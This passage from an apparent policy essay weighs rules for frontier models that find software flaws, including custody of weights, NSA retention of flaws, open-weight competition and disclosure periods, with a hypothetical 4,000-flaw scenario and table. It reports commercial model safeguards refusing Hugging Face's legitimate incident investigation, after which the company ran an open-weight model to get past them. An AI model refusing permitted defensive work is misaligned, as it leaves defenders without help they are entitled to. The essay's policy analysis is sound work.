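Most people who use a frontier model have no interest in zero-days. Rules designed for exploits could take a useful tool away from them and even hurt defenders. According to Aspen Digital's review of the months after Mythos Preview, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help when it investigated the July break-in, so the company had to run the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The review concludes that the government should help defenders get capable models rather than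 restrict the models.

But custody rules don't have to stop civilians from using a model. A hospital can send requests to the developer's servers while the developer guards the weights as carefully as the NSA should guard an exploit. Developers could also loosen the safeguards for verified defenders, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. This arrangement doesn't work for open-weight models, because their users need their own copies of the weights. A strict custody rule would amount to a ban on releasing those models, and such a ban would have left Hugging Face without its fallback.

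State control could also turn a defensive tool into an offensive one. If the law treated weights like exploits, the NSA's expertise would make it an obvious choice to oversee them, but the agency also has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed. Companies might not resist state control. RUSI points out that a developer can gain commercially from being a trusted government partner, and that a company the government has just penalised has little power to refuse a request.

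Lawmakers could reduce that danger by giving control to a civilian department and adopting the ban on keeping flaws found during a review. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk, and even the president could not do so by another route. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether an agency had secretly kept a flaw, however, and a civilian department can also use its power badly. Commerce, for example, issued the June export directive, after which Anthropic cut off all its customers. Leaving companies alone would not keep intelligence agencies away either, since the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement.

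Open-weight models may make any restriction pointless within months. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* cites Aisle's test of eight small models, all of which detected the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. The models were given the relevant code and did not have to search for it. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words). If attackers can soon download a model that is nearly as good as Mythos, restrictions on American companies will mostly burden people who obey the law.

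A lead of a few months can still be valuable. Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in less than two months, according to Aspen Digital, though fixing them was slower. Good security can protect a longer lead for an unreleased model. The objection does suggest that restrictions on access to a model should expire, perhaps when independent testers find that an open-weight model is as good at producing exploits.

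### One model and 4,000 flaws

Suppose an AI company finishes training a model in January and its staff soon confirm 4,000 new flaws in widely used software. One is the flaw in the document program, and the NSA would like to use that flaw against the ministry. The rules in force would determine what happens next.

| Proposal | Who decides | When | What happens to the document program's flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
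| Custody rules | A regulator sets the security standard and the company applies it | Before the training ends | Nothing changes |
| Shared access rules | A coordinating body chooses the first users | Before wider release | The document company may get to search its own code |
| Capability reporting | Commerce decides which agencies to tell | After the company reports, within seven days | An agency may learn of it before the vendor does |
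| Required fixing period | The government runs the review and vendors write the patches | During the 30 days before release | The government cannot keep it if reviewers find it |
| Duty to disclose | The law decides | As soon as someone confirms the flaw | The vendor learns of it |
| Waiting for data | The company | When it chooses | The company follows its own policy |

Most of these proposals could be combined, and adopting one alone can leave a gap. With capability reporting alone, the government might know about the document program's flaw within a week, while it waited for months in the company's backlog. During that time, the hospital in Ohio would be exposed, and the NSA might be able to use the flaw. A rule that vendors must hear about a flaw no later than the government would close this gap.

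The CSIS ban has a gap too, because it covers only flaws found during the government's review. The NSA could wait until the review ended, run the released model on the document program and find the same flaw. If the vendor still didn't know about it, the agency could ask the ERB for permission to keep it.

After 30 days, vendors would probably have fixed only a small share of the 4,000 flaws, and someone would have to decide whether to release the model anyway. Under the CSIS plan, the company could normally release it, because the government would need an unusually strong reason to delay it further. Under Just Security's proposal, a regulator could stop the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model for another 45 days, but only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. If the government was still waiting for better data, the company would decide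 alone.
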